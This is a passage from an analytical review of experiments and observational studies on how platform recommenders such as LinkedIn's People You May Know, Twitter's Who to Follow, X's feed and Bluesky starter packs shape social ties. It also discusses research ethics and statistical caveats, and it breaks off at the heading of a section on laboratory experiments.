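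Two billion connections among 16 million members is about 125 each. Even if every member had gained 0.6 of a tie, the gain would be just under 10 million connections, or about half of one per cent of the total. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same connections, but it shows that far more connections can form during an experiment than are caused by it.

Every group had People You May Know, so the tests measured the effect of adjusting the feature and don't show that it hardly matters. LinkedIn's *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012) estimates that recommendations account for more than half of all connections, but that share can include connections members might have made anyway. To measure the share that recommendations caused, LinkedIn would need a holdout group of randomly chosen members who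 see no suggestions.

### Chance as an instrument

Comparing LinkedIn members who have many weak ties with members who have few would not show whether weak ties help people find work. Someone who wants to leave a job may add dozens of near-strangers as contacts and also send forty applications. If that person then gets a job, the applications alone may explain it.

The researchers dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, something that can affect the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Their instrument was the version of People You May Know that each member happened to get.

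Suppose LinkedIn gives two versions to a million members each. The version that favours distant contacts leads its group to form 200,000 more weak ties than the other group, and 200 more of its members change jobs. Both groups contain about the same number of ambitious people, because chance decided who went where. If the versions differ only in whom they suggest, the extra job moves must come from the extra ties:

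effect of one weak tie = difference in job moves / difference in weak ties = 200 / 200,000 = 0.001

Each additional weak tie therefore leads to a job move one time in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and the real calculation was more complicated because some versions also changed the number of strong ties. Several versions changed weak and strong ties by different amounts, so the researchers could estimate a separate effect for each kind. They first predicted each member's new ties from the assigned version alone, then related job moves to those predictions.

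The method fails if a version affects people's careers in some other way. The researchers found that the versions had not noticeably changed how much members posted, commented or messaged, apart from activity with their new contacts, and LinkedIn had not changed its job recommendations. The method also assumes that nobody forms fewer weak ties because the software suggests more of them. The result applies to the members who respond to suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions were slightly younger than other members and more active in looking for work.

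### Whose employer people joined

The researchers counted a "job transmission" when a member joined a company where a contact had started at least a year earlier, provided the two had been connected for at least a year. No one recorded whether the contact helped the member get the job. If Dev starts at a hospital and Ana, who has been connected to him for at least a year, takes a job there two years after he did, that counts even if Dev never mentioned the vacancy.

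In the raw data, people were more likely to join the employers of their closer contacts, as earlier research on Facebook had found. In the randomised comparison, however, the chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job. Ties to people with ten shared contacts were about twice as likely to lead to a job as ties to people with more than twenty, according to the NZ Herald. Both chances were at most a few in a thousand for each new tie.

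The results on job moves come from the 2015 round, though news coverage gave the impression that they came from a test on 20 million people. That round had about a fifth as many members as the two rounds together, and almost 99 per cent of its data came from the United States. Job transmissions take a long time to measure and the 2019 round was too recent, so the researchers used it to study job applications over three months. Weak ties also increased applications, especially to industries that rely heavily on information technology. In industries that use less software and fewer robots, strong ties led to more applications than weak ones.

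The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can change people's working lives through the ties it encourages, although the change for the average member was very small. Two of the five researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees, and checking the results against individual records requires the company's permission.

### The dispute over consent

LinkedIn did not tell members that it was running the tests, as Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) reported. The company said it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, which let it use members' data for research. It also said its methods involved no "experimentation on members", which is hard to reconcile with a published paper that reports millions of experimental subjects.

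The NZ Herald noted that neither LinkedIn's privacy policy nor its policy for outside researchers tells members that the company may experiment on them. The latter policy forbids outside researchers to run tests on members. The journal Science, which published the study, said it had understood that LinkedIn's user agreements covered the tests.

Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, rejected that defence in The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*. Informed consent means that people know they are subjects, understand the risks, can ask questions and can refuse. A LinkedIn member would have had to read 46 pages of legal documents to learn that research was possible, and could refuse only by closing the account. American rules on human research apply to institutions that receive federal money, so they did not apply to LinkedIn. MIT's ethics board approved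 the study, but Klugman questioned what information the application had included. When telling people a study's purpose would spoil it, he noted, researchers can get general consent beforehand and explain afterwards, but LinkedIn did neither.

Facebook had faced similar criticism eight years earlier. For one week it altered the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 people saw, and it treated their acceptance of its terms as informed consent.

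Sinan Aral of MIT, the LinkedIn study's lead author, argued that a company learns from such a test how to build a better algorithm for everyone. The argument has some merit, because a company that changes its recommender without a test also alters people's prospects, but doesn't find out how. But LinkedIn told the newspaper that it had made no related change to People You May Know, although it had applied the findings to other features, such as notices that a contact is hiring.

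Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author, said that no one "was put at a disadvantage to find a job", but the study's results make that hard to accept. Each of the 2019 versions that reduced weak ties went to about 900,000 members. If one version left members with an average of 0.2 fewer weak ties, and a weak tie leads to a job move four times in a thousand, the loss is 720 job moves. Both assumptions are at the high end of the published ranges, and extra strong ties would have made up part of the loss. The risk to any one member was below one in a thousand, which is presumably why it seemed negligible to the company. But hundreds of people would still have missed a job move without knowing they were in a test.

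### Twenty suggestions for new Twitter users

In 2016, Twitter tested whether new users stay longer if the accounts they follow come from several separate circles. Earlier studies had found that people with such varied contacts are more active on social networks, but none had assigned the contacts at random. For *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) drew a random sample of 4.2 million people who joined during the study period.

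New users could choose topics and import their phone and email contacts. They then saw a page of suggested accounts, drawn mainly from those contacts and the contacts' friends. The researchers altered only this page. They treated two accounts as similar if many of the same people followed both. The similarity score is the number of shared followers divided by the square root of the product of the two follower counts, so two accounts with 100 followers each and 8 in common score 0.08.

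For each new user, the researchers grouped the candidates into clusters of similar accounts. About 500,000 people, or 12 per cent of the sample, had enough candidates in at least three clusters to take part. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one of four groups:

| Group | The 20 accounts at the top of the list |
|---|---|
| High similarity | 20 from the largest cluster |
| Medium similarity | 10 from each of the two largest clusters |
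| Low similarity | 7 from each of the two largest clusters and 6 from the third |
| Control | Twitter's usual suggestions |

About 2 per cent of the eligible users, roughly 10,000 people across the four groups, followed exactly the 20 accounts on the list, helped by a "follow all" button. Among them, the accounts a person followed had an average similarity of 0.084 in the high-similarity group and 0.051 in the low-similarity group, a difference of 64 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, were 0.075 to 0.093 and 0.044 to 0.058. The gap remained when the researchers measured it again later.

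Among users who ended up following 30 accounts, similarity barely differed between the groups, because these users had mixed the promoted accounts with others. The software strongly influenced the few users who accepted its whole list, but had much less influence on those who made some choices of their own.

Three months after joining, the groups were equally likely to be using Twitter. This comparison covers only the people who followed the whole list. With their average rate of return set at 1, the interval for the difference between the high- and low-similarity groups is fairly wide, from −0.04 to 0.07. The groups also posted and liked about the same number of tweets.

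Restricting the comparison in this way could mislead if the high-similarity and low-similarity lists appealed to different sorts of people. Su and colleagues found little sign of this. Across the groups, 1.8 to 2.1 per cent of users followed everything, and those who did had similar devices, countries and languages.

Among Twitter users in general, those with more varied contacts were more likely to stay. The link was much weaker among eligible users who saw the usual suggestions, which suggests that people who build varied networks differ from others to begin with. *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties* (Sanz-Cruzado and Castells, 2018) cites other researchers' observation that more varied suggestions on LinkedIn went together with more engagement, but the same doubt applies to that observation.

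Three-month retention was a standard measure of success at Twitter. If it stays the same when the similarity of people's contacts changes by 64 per cent, a team that tracks retention could reshape newcomers' networks without noticing. Stanford University's ethics board approved the experiment, judging the risk to users minimal because every suggested account came from Twitter's normal pool of candidates.

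### A label that says "same hometown"

The experiments at LinkedIn and Twitter changed whom people saw, while Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, changed only what people learned about a person already on the screen. Sun worked at the University of Southern California and Taylor at Facebook, and they ran the test on a large social network they do not name.

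The network's mobile app let users swipe through profile cards of people who were not yet their friends. A card could show that the two had the same current city, hometown, employer or school, or had liked the same pages. Over a few weeks, and for more than 50 million pairs of people, the software randomly showed or hid each shared item with equal probability. Which items were shown did not affect the order of the cards. Anyone who received a friend request saw the same notification whatever the sender had seen, so any effect had to start with the sender.

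The table gives the results for pairs who had one or two things in common. It compares cards that displayed all of these things with cards that displayed none of them. The counts are rounded.

| Pairs | Views in each group | Friendships, nothing displayed | Friendships, everything displayed | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mutual friends, one thing in common | 6.8 million | 5,800 | 6,200 | 7.3% |
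| No mutual friends, two things in common | 2.2 million | 1,400 | 1,600 | 10.3% |
| Mutual friends, one thing in common | 11 million | 52,000 | 52,000 | 0.6% |
| Mutual friends, two things in common | 870,000 | 6,900 | 7,000 | 1.6% |

The increases are statistically clear for pairs without mutual friends (the paper's introduction gives the lower one as 7.1 per cent), but too small to distinguish from chance for pairs with mutual friends.

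An increase of 7 or 10 per cent is sizeable for a line of text, but it amounts to about 60 extra friendships per million views, because fewer than one view in a thousand led to a friendship between people with no mutual friends. Of every 107 friendships that formed after a user saw the one thing in common, and so might be attributed to it, about 100 would have formed without it.

Sun and Taylor attribute the difference between the two kinds of pair to how much people learn from the label. Suppose Ana already thinks it 80 per cent likely that Dev comes from her hometown, because they have friends in common, but only 10 per cent likely that Farid does. If she values a shared hometown at b, a label confirming it adds b × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2b to Dev's appeal and b × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9b to Farid's.

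They tested this idea by scoring how surprising each shared hometown was as −log₂(p), where p is the chance that a profile the user views has that hometown. A town on half of those profiles scores 1, and a town on one in 1,024 scores 10. Among people with no mutual friends, the label generally had more effect when the town was rarer. One result fits this idea less well. When a pair without mutual friends had two things in common and the card showed only one, friend requests rose by 3.6 per cent but friendships rose by only 0.2 per cent.

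The paper presents the label as a way to make friendships more diverse, but whether it does so depends on which kind of diversity one measures. The label creates ties between people with no mutual friends, which would make a network less clustered. But every pair in the test had something in common, and the label works by pointing that out. Two strangers who become friends because they come from the same small town add to homophily by hometown.

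The test also does not show that anyone ended up with more friends. Each user saw some cards with labels and some without, and may have sent requests to the labelled people instead of to others. If users have a rough limit on how many people they will add, labels could change whom they befriend without increasing their number of friends. Sun and Taylor acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by giving some users labels on every card and other users none. The company introduced the labels for everyone without waiting for that test. Friends who connected after seeing a label liked and commented on each other's posts about as much as other new friends did.

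### Whole groups at IBM

In 2010, Elizabeth Daly and co-authors avoided part of this difficulty in a study on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, by giving everyone in a group the same recommender. According to *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016), the IBM team divided users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one of four algorithms. One used friends of friends, and others compared the content people had produced. The team then measured the network that formed within each group.

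Friend-of-friend suggestions gave a disproportionate share of new contacts to people who were already popular. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells report that the algorithms also differed in how much triadic closure they produced and in how they affected betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

The researchers could observe a whole network under each algorithm, so they could study inequality between popular and unpopular people, which an ordinary A/B test handles badly. But this design makes the experiment effectively much smaller than the number of users suggests. If one group of 600 happens to include a few well-connected managers, its network may turn out more unequal whatever the algorithm does, and having hundreds of other people in the group doesn't correct for that. The published summaries also don't make clear whether IBM formed the groups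 at random. The result agrees with what other researchers later found on Twitter, but on its own it is weaker evidence than the larger tests.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All four of those tests needed the company's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without X's cooperation, using a setting the platform already offered. In 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers paid people to use one or the other for about seven weeks that summer.

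The researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who were on X at least several times a month. Participants could earn up to 10 dollars. Of the 8,363 people who consented, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, so some people switched in each direction and others did not switch. Around 85 per cent said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

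At the end, 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. The results below are for participants who started on the chronological feed, 556 of whom shared their lists.

| Followed at least one | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to algorithmic feed | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |
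| Political activist account | 12.0% | 14.4% | 2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) |

A difference of 3.7 points in groups of this size is about ten people. The interval runs from almost no effect to one that would nearly double the share of people following a conservative account. The interval for activists of any persuasion includes zero. When Gauthier and colleagues also used a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics, the result for activists was clearer, an increase of 0.13 standard deviations with an interval of 0.01 to 0.25. Conservative activists accounted for all of that increase. The researchers examined many types of account, so a result or two of this strength can turn up by chance.

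Evidence from the feeds makes chance a less likely explanation. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm showed activists' posts 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and news organisations' posts 58 per cent less often. It also favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. After seven weeks, the share of conservative material in the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the other group's. The chronological feed shows only accounts that a person follows, so this difference came from the accounts they followed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

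Switching away from the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on whether people followed conservative accounts. Among 1,831 people who started on that feed and shared their lists of accounts they followed, about 10 per cent followed a conservative account whether they stayed or switched. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a difference of 0.2 percentage points, with an interval of about −2.5 to 2.9. A drop of 3.7 points is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

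Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the lasting effect of follows. If the algorithm leads a user to follow an activist, the user keeps seeing the activist's posts after turning the algorithm off. They offer this as a reason why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics ran in cooperation with Meta, found no effect on political attitudes when it moved people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. If years of algorithmic suggestions had already shaped whom the participants followed, turning off the algorithm for a few months would not have undone that. On X, switching the algorithm off did not change political attitudes either, but switching it on did. Users who switched it on became more conservative in their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), while their party allegiance stayed the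 same.

Another possible explanation is that people who started on the chronological feed, which they had chosen over the default, react differently to algorithms than people who never changed the setting. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not rule out differences in personality. The platforms also differ, and the Meta results concern attitudes, not whom people followed.

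Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that experts it consulted thought the study rigorous. Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributed the effect to optimisation for engagement, not to any political preference in the algorithm. On this view, the algorithm promoted whatever attracted attention, which in that place and year was more often conservative. The experiment cannot distinguish this from deliberate favouritism, because both would show the same people the same posts. Sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that the participants were already frequent users, so the results don't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

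Following an account is also very different from meeting someone. An activist with half a million followers has no relationship with most of them. But the experiment shows that a feed can create ties without recommending people. A count of clicks on Who to Follow would have missed these follows, because users found the accounts through their posts.

### How large the influence is

The size of these effects depends heavily on the denominator. The things-in-common label raised friendships between strangers by 7 to 10 per cent, or by 60 friendships per million views. Twitter's lists changed the similarity of people's contacts by 64 per cent, but only among the one eligible user in fifty who followed the whole list. On X, roughly one person in 27 followed a conservative account when they otherwise would not have, though the margin of error is wide. At LinkedIn, the difference per member was a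 fraction of one connection. IBM's study, as later researchers describe it, supports a conclusion about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

Influence was strongest where people had little other information. In pairs with one or two things in common, the label increased friendships much more between people with no mutual friends than between people who had some. New users who pressed "follow all" got the network the experimenters had picked for them. This matters for matchmaking services that present one person at a time, because their users have even less to compare a suggestion with. But none of the five experiments tested such a service, so these results don't show how large the effect would be there.

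We can probably learn little from these figures about the total effect of people recommenders. At LinkedIn, at Twitter and on Sun and Taylor's network, every group kept receiving suggestions, and the versions tested had much in common. The difference between two similar recommenders can be small even if the difference between having one and having none is large. The tests also lasted weeks or months, and all but IBM's mixed their versions within a single network, where one group's new ties can affect another's.

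Small differences per person add up when a company applies them to everyone. At LinkedIn, a version that changed the number of weak ties by an average of 0.2 per member would have altered 180,000 professional connections among the 900,000 members who received it. No member could have noticed so small a difference, but LinkedIn could detect it by comparing that group's average with the control group's.

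## Before-and-after and matched studies of recommenders in use

Experimenters at LinkedIn and Twitter compared versions of a recommender that everyone already had. When a platform launches its first recommender, researchers can compare having one with having none. If people form 100 new ties a day in July, before the launch, and 125 a day in August, after it, and nothing else changed, the launch caused the extra 25. Everyone gets the feature within days, so the comparison also avoids the interference that distorts A/B tests.

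A before-and-after comparison fails if the number of ties would have changed anyway. A growing platform gains more ties every month, and students make friends when term starts. The company may also have changed something else in the same week without announcing it. Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (2016), found that average film ratings on Netflix jumped by about 0.12 on a five-point scale around March 12, 2004. They found no public record of a change at that time, and Netflix did not respond to their request for information.

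Suggestions can also lead people to connect sooner than they otherwise would have. If a suggestion prompts Ana to befriend Dev in August, when she would have done so in October anyway, a comparison that ends in August counts the friendship as caused by the suggestion, even though the network would be the same by Christmas without it.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by focusing on the days around the launch. In regression discontinuity, they fit one curve to the data from before the launch and another to the data from after, then measure the gap between the two on the launch date. They can repeat the calculation for dates on which nothing happened. If there are jumps on those dates too, the jump at the launch is weak evidence that the launch had an effect. A narrow window leaves less time for other changes to interfere, but it captures only people's first reaction.

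### Twitter before and after Who to Follow

Twitter launched Who to Follow on July 30, 2010, and extended it to all users over about a week. It typically showed three accounts at a time and often named a mutual contact. In a 2016 study, Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout week.

New follows rose from an average of 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Su and colleagues give the increase as 22 per cent, although the rounded figures work out at 23. If the recommender caused the whole rise, it accounted for 1.8 million of the 9.5 million daily follows, or about 19 per cent. This is a net gain, so the recommender caused more follows than that if some of its suggestions displaced other follows.

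Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the rise remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week. But the 22 per cent figure compares the unadjusted averages. The midpoints of the two periods are five weeks apart, so if follows had been growing by 1 per cent a week anyway, they would have reached about 8.1 million a day without the recommender. The share of follows caused by the recommender would then be 15 per cent instead of 19.

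Su and colleagues reconstructed the daily follow totals from a record of the network made in August 2011, so follows that people had dropped by then are missing. If users unfollowed suggested accounts sooner than accounts they had found themselves, the true initial effect was larger than measured. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the extra follows would probably have happened later without the recommender.

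### Why popular accounts gained most

After the launch, accounts with 100,000 or more followers gained new followers about 50 per cent faster, while accounts with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15 per cent faster. On the same assumption as before, the recommender caused a third of the largest accounts' new follows and about an eighth of the small accounts'.

Su and colleagues proved that a simple friend-of-friend recommender doesn't suggest famous people disproportionately often, which would have been an obvious explanation. Their recommender takes two random steps, from Ana to an account she follows, then to an account that one follows. They assumed a network in which each person has a fixed number of followers and follows a fixed number of accounts, but the connections are otherwise random. One can build such a network by cutting every follow into two halves, leaving one with the follower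 and the other with the person followed, and rejoining the halves at random.

Wherever the first step leads, the second step goes along a randomly joined follow. The far end of that follow is about equally likely to be any of the halves that belong to people followed. If there are E follows in the network and Dev has d followers, he owns d of those E halves, so

chance that the software suggests Dev ≈ d / E

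The exact chance for anyone other than Ana is (d / E) × (1 − ε), where ε is the ratio of Ana's followers to the accounts she follows, divided by E − 1. This correction is needed because the walk is slightly more likely than chance to return to Ana, and it is tiny in a large network. Someone with 10,000 followers is therefore suggested a hundred times as often as someone with 100, which is the same rate per follower.

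Real networks are far from random, so the researchers checked the result against a week of Twitter's suggestions from October 2015. The number of suggestions per follower varied by at most a factor of two between accounts with a few followers and accounts with over 10 million. The most popular accounts got somewhat fewer per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted its software to suggest them less.

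If suggestions are proportional to followers, they should add the same number of percentage points to every account's growth rate. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1 per cent a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3 per cent. If suggestions added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts would grow 50 per cent faster and the small ones 17 per cent faster, which is close to what happened.

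More generally, if an account with x followers naturally gains g(x) followers a day and suggestions add another cx, where c is a constant, the relative gain is cx / g(x). This increases with x whenever natural growth is less than proportional to popularity. Natural growth on Twitter may have been less than proportional partly because popular people's audiences overlap. Accounts with 1,000 followers typically had about a million distinct followers of followers, or 1,000 per follower, while accounts with a million followers had only about ten per follower.

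In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, friend-of-friend suggestions favoured popular people less than natural growth did, but on Twitter the suggestions favoured popular people more than natural growth did. The same kind of software can therefore narrow or widen the gap between popular and unpopular people, depending on how the network grows without it.

Users' choices probably added to the effect. In the 2015 data, users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate. It is hard to tell how much this mattered in 2010 because Twitter no longer had the records of suggestions from the launch.

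The overall shape of the network changed less than one might expect from these figures. The share of new follows that went to accounts with 10,000 or fewer followers fell from 75 to 71 per cent, and the share that were returned fell from 38 to 36 per cent. The share that closed a triangle, by linking two people who already had a contact in common, rose from 72 to 75 per cent. It would have reached 77 per cent if all 1.8 million extra follows had closed a triangle, so roughly nine in ten of them did. The median number of triangles closed per follow rose from five to seven.

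In *Recommendation systems on social networks*, Su and colleagues (2018) compare this study with the later randomised test of Who to Follow, which measured changes in individual users' networks. The launch is better evidence about the whole network, but only for 2010. Su and colleagues also point out that Twitter might not have been more equal without an algorithm, because users could have turned to published lists of people to follow, which might have favoured celebrities even more.

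### Facebook's backlog of possible friends

Facebook introduced People You May Know on March 26, 2008. Outsiders can study the launch because a public dataset covers friendships among about 60,000 Facebook users in New Orleans from September 2006 to January 2009.

Before the launch, these users formed an average of 314 friendships a day. Malik and Pfeffer used regression discontinuity to estimate how many more they formed immediately afterwards. The estimate depended on how much weight they gave to days further from the launch. At the narrowest setting they report, 25 days, the increase was 319 friendships a day, and at 50, 75 and 100 days it was 278, 228 and 201. Another model gave 356, but its margins of error performed poorly in their checks.

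If 314 new friendships a day is the right baseline, People You May Know caused between 39 and 53 per cent of the friendships that formed just after it appeared. But 314 is an average over the whole period before the launch. If the daily number had been rising, it was above 314 just before the launch, and the feature caused a smaller share.

Zignani, Gaito and colleagues (2014), in *Link and Triadic Closure Delay*, used the same data to measure how long each pair of friends had both been on Facebook before they connected. They took each person's first friendship as the date of joining. In the week of the launch, 60 per cent of new friendships had been possible for more than six months, and 20 per cent for more than a year.

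These long delays suggest that the software caused many of the friendships. If Ana and a former classmate had both been on Facebook for a year without connecting, they were probably not about to do so in that particular week. But the delays also suggest that the software was working through a backlog of such pairs. After the summer of 2008, the share of long-delayed friendships was back at its earlier level. A backlog would also help explain why Malik and Pfeffer's estimate shrinks as they include more distant days, although a wider window can also blur a sudden jump. Their figures are best read as the effect in the first weeks, which may have been much larger than the effect a year later.

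A change in the kind of friendships people formed lasted longer. Zignani and colleagues found that before the launch, each new friendship closed about 1.5 triangles, similar to the figure for the Chinese network Renren. After the launch, the number rose quickly and settled at three or four. Malik and Pfeffer estimated a 64 per cent increase, from 6.03 triangles per friendship to almost 10. When they tested other dates, their method found a possible break only from two days before the launch to four days after it, so the timing of the increase fits the launch well.

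The levels differ so much partly because the data have gaps. Malik and Pfeffer found that 41 per cent of the rows had no date and 47 per cent repeated other rows. They removed the repeats and treated undated friendships as existing from the start, which gives every new friendship more chances to close a triangle. Zignani and colleagues reported that only 6 per cent of friendships lacked a date, and left those out. The data also cover only about half of the users in the New Orleans network, those with visible profiles. These gaps would not easily produce a jump on one day, but they make the exact size of the jump uncertain. Facebook also launched a new site design on July 20, 2008, so a comparison that ran into August would mix the effects of two changes.

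### Matching users on Tumblr

When researchers don't have a recommender's launch date, they can compare ties that followed a recommendation with ties that did not. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, studied the blogging platform Tumblr and the photo-sharing site Flickr. They had recommendation data only for Tumblr, so their findings about recommendations do not apply to Flickr.

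Tumblr showed four suggested blogs beside a user's feed. For follows made from January 2015 onwards, the researchers combined the log of suggestions on screen with the log of follows. They counted a follow as recommended if the user made it shortly after the blog's name appeared among the suggestions, and as spontaneous otherwise. The recommended follows are therefore attributed ties, and they exclude any follow where the user noticed a suggested blog but looked it up a week later.

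The recommended blogs were much more popular than the others, with a median follower count about ten times as high. They were also closer to the user's existing contacts. The median score for overlap between two accounts' contacts was four times as high for recommended follows as for spontaneous ones. Zhang and colleagues say this study showed that recommended links were "less biased towards popular users", but Aiello and Barbieri found the opposite and noted that their result agreed with the study of Twitter's launch.

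Aiello and Barbieri then asked whether recommendations make users' choices more alike. People who accept suggestions may have different tastes from people who don't, so the researchers matched users who had joined Tumblr less than 30 days apart and whose first one to five follows were the same blogs in the same order. This gave about 25,000 groups. Within each group, they compared users whose next follow was recommended with users whose next follow was spontaneous.

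The researchers measured variety by normalised entropy, which is zero if everyone in a group chooses the same blog and one if everyone chooses a different blog. If four people split evenly between two blogs, the value is 0.5. Variety was higher among the users who followed a recommendation, whether the group had one earlier follow in common or five.

This variety is compatible with the preference for popular blogs. If people who all follow the same three blogs look for a fourth on their own, many may pick the same famous one. Tumblr drew its suggestions from a larger pool and reshuffled them at random each time the page loaded, so it could send each person to a different popular blog. Aiello and Barbieri suggest the reshuffling as a possible reason for their result. The variety is between users, not within any one user's network, so Ana's blogs could all be similar to one another and still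 differ from Dev's.

The matching controls for users' early tastes but not for other differences between them. Tumblr users chose whether to follow a suggestion, and those who did may have been more adventurous than those who searched for a blog by name. The comparison group also had the suggestion box on the page and may have ignored it, so the study doesn't compare people who saw suggestions with people who saw none. The study is reasonable evidence that users who accepted suggestions made more varied choices, but weaker evidence that the suggestions caused the variety.

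The researchers also tested whether software could use network structure and account age to distinguish recommended follows from others. Given one of each, it picked out the recommended follow about 80 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable to identify individual ties, but it shows that recommendations leave a statistical trace that is detectable without the logs.

### Lists made by people on Bluesky

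Bluesky, a social network similar to X, introduced starter packs in June 2024. A starter pack is a list of up to 150 accounts, such as those of climate scientists, that any user can compile and others can follow with one click. Starter packs therefore show what happens when people, rather than a ranking algorithm, suggest whom to follow.

Because almost everything on Bluesky is public, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) could collect the activity of all 25 million users up to the end of 2024 for *Bootstrapping Social Networks*. Bluesky does not record when someone uses a starter pack, so the researchers looked for the rapid bursts of follows that the "follow all" button produces and assigned each burst to the pack whose members it matched best.

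The study traced 309 million follows to starter packs, or 19.95 per cent of all follow links on the network. On the busiest days, starter packs accounted for up to 43 per cent of new follows. Only about 1.1 million people, or 4.4 per cent of users, had pressed "follow all", each following about 280 accounts that way on average.

Some of the ties attributed to starter packs might have formed anyway, since someone who had just left X might have searched for many of the same climate scientists by name. Balduf and colleagues call their count a lower bound on the use of starter packs, because it misses people who opened a pack and followed only two or three of its members. But it could also wrongly include people who used other tools for following many accounts at once, if those tools leave similar bursts of follows.

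By the end of 2024, 93.82 per cent of these follows were still in place. This suggests that people did not regret them, but many were only weeks old, because starter pack use surged after the US election in November. People may also not bother to remove accounts they added in bulk. Without the same figure for other follows, it is hard to say whether 93.82 per cent is high.

To estimate the effect of being included in a pack, the researchers matched members with non-members whose accounts were of a similar age and had similar numbers of followers, posts and likes. Four weeks after inclusion, members had gained 85 per cent more new followers than their matches. A statistical check suggested that the effect would remain even if a hidden difference tripled the odds of inclusion. Fame outside Bluesky could be such a difference. A well-known journalist new to Bluesky may have as few followers as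 other newcomers, but is far more likely to be included in a pack and to attract followers without one.

Human curators also favoured people who were already popular. Accounts that appeared in many starter packs had more followers than others even before the feature existed, and the gap widened afterwards. A fifth of the packs produced 97 per cent of the follows. Balduf and colleagues also found that some creators asked for money to include people, so curators, like platforms, can have commercial interests.

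When Balduf and colleagues deleted every starter-pack follow from their data, the average number of accounts that people followed fell from 62 to 50. But the largest group in which everyone can reach everyone else through a chain of follows shrank only from 16.61 to 16.58 million accounts. They infer that starter packs mainly strengthened existing communities. However, a network this dense would probably stay almost as connected after losing a fifth of its ties at random, so the result is weak evidence about where the deleted ties were. Deleting ties from a finished network also doesn't show how it would have grown without them, because any friendships that people made through those ties remain in the data.

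In *Who Belongs Together?*, Adleyba and Varol (2026) found that members of the same pack are more likely to follow each other back than members of different packs on the same broad topic. This may mean curators are good at recognising existing communities. But the researchers collected the follow data in April 2026, after people had been using the packs, so some members may follow each other because a pack brought them together. They also studied only the 2,718 packs through which at least five people had joined, about 1 per cent of those they retrieved.

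### The claim that recommendations account for half of all ties

LinkedIn has estimated that algorithms account for more than half of the links on its professional network. Zhang and colleagues repeat this estimate in a sentence that also mentions Facebook and Twitter, but it applies only to LinkedIn. LinkedIn was already giving the estimate in 2012, when its engineers still listed A/B testing on a network as an open problem.

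The figure is the share of connections attributed to recommendations, some of which might have formed anyway. Aiello and Barbieri cite research on Amazon which found that 75 per cent of clicks on recommended products would probably have happened without the recommendation. If the same were true of LinkedIn connections, and half were attributed to recommendations, then recommendations would have caused only an eighth of all connections. But connecting with people differs from clicking on products, so the proportion for LinkedIn could be much higher or lower.

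The estimates also cover different sets of ties. The Twitter and Facebook figures are shares of the new ties formed soon after a launch, while the LinkedIn figure and the lower Bluesky figure are shares of all ties on each network.

| Platform | Year | Measure | Figure | Attributed or caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (New Orleans) | 2008 | Share of new friendships just after the launch of People You May Know | 39–53%, with the earlier average as baseline | Caused, if the launch explains the whole jump |
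| Twitter | 2010 | Share of new follows in the weeks after the launch of Who to Follow | About 19% | Caused, if the launch explains the whole rise |
| LinkedIn | 2012 | Share of all connections credited to recommendations | Over 50% | Attributed |
| Bluesky | 2024 | Share of all follow links traced to starter packs | 19.95% | Attributed |
| Bluesky | 2024 | Share of new follows traced to starter packs, at the daily peak | 43% | Attributed |

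## Laboratory experiments in which an AI rearranges a group

In a laboratory, researchers can observe how networks grow without an AI's suggestions, whereas on a working platform they have to estimate it. They recruit several separate groups of strangers and let an AI suggest ties in only some of them. Unlike in an A/B test on a platform, the suggestions can't affect the comparison groups, because people in different groups can't meet. The researchers record every tie that people make or break, and they know what the AI is supposed to achieve because they wrote its rules or decided what to reward it for.

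These experiments are limited because the groups are small, the sessions last around half an hour, and the participants are anonymous and there for the money. A tie between two people means only that their choices affect each other's earnings, or that they share a chat group.

### One round of the cooperation game

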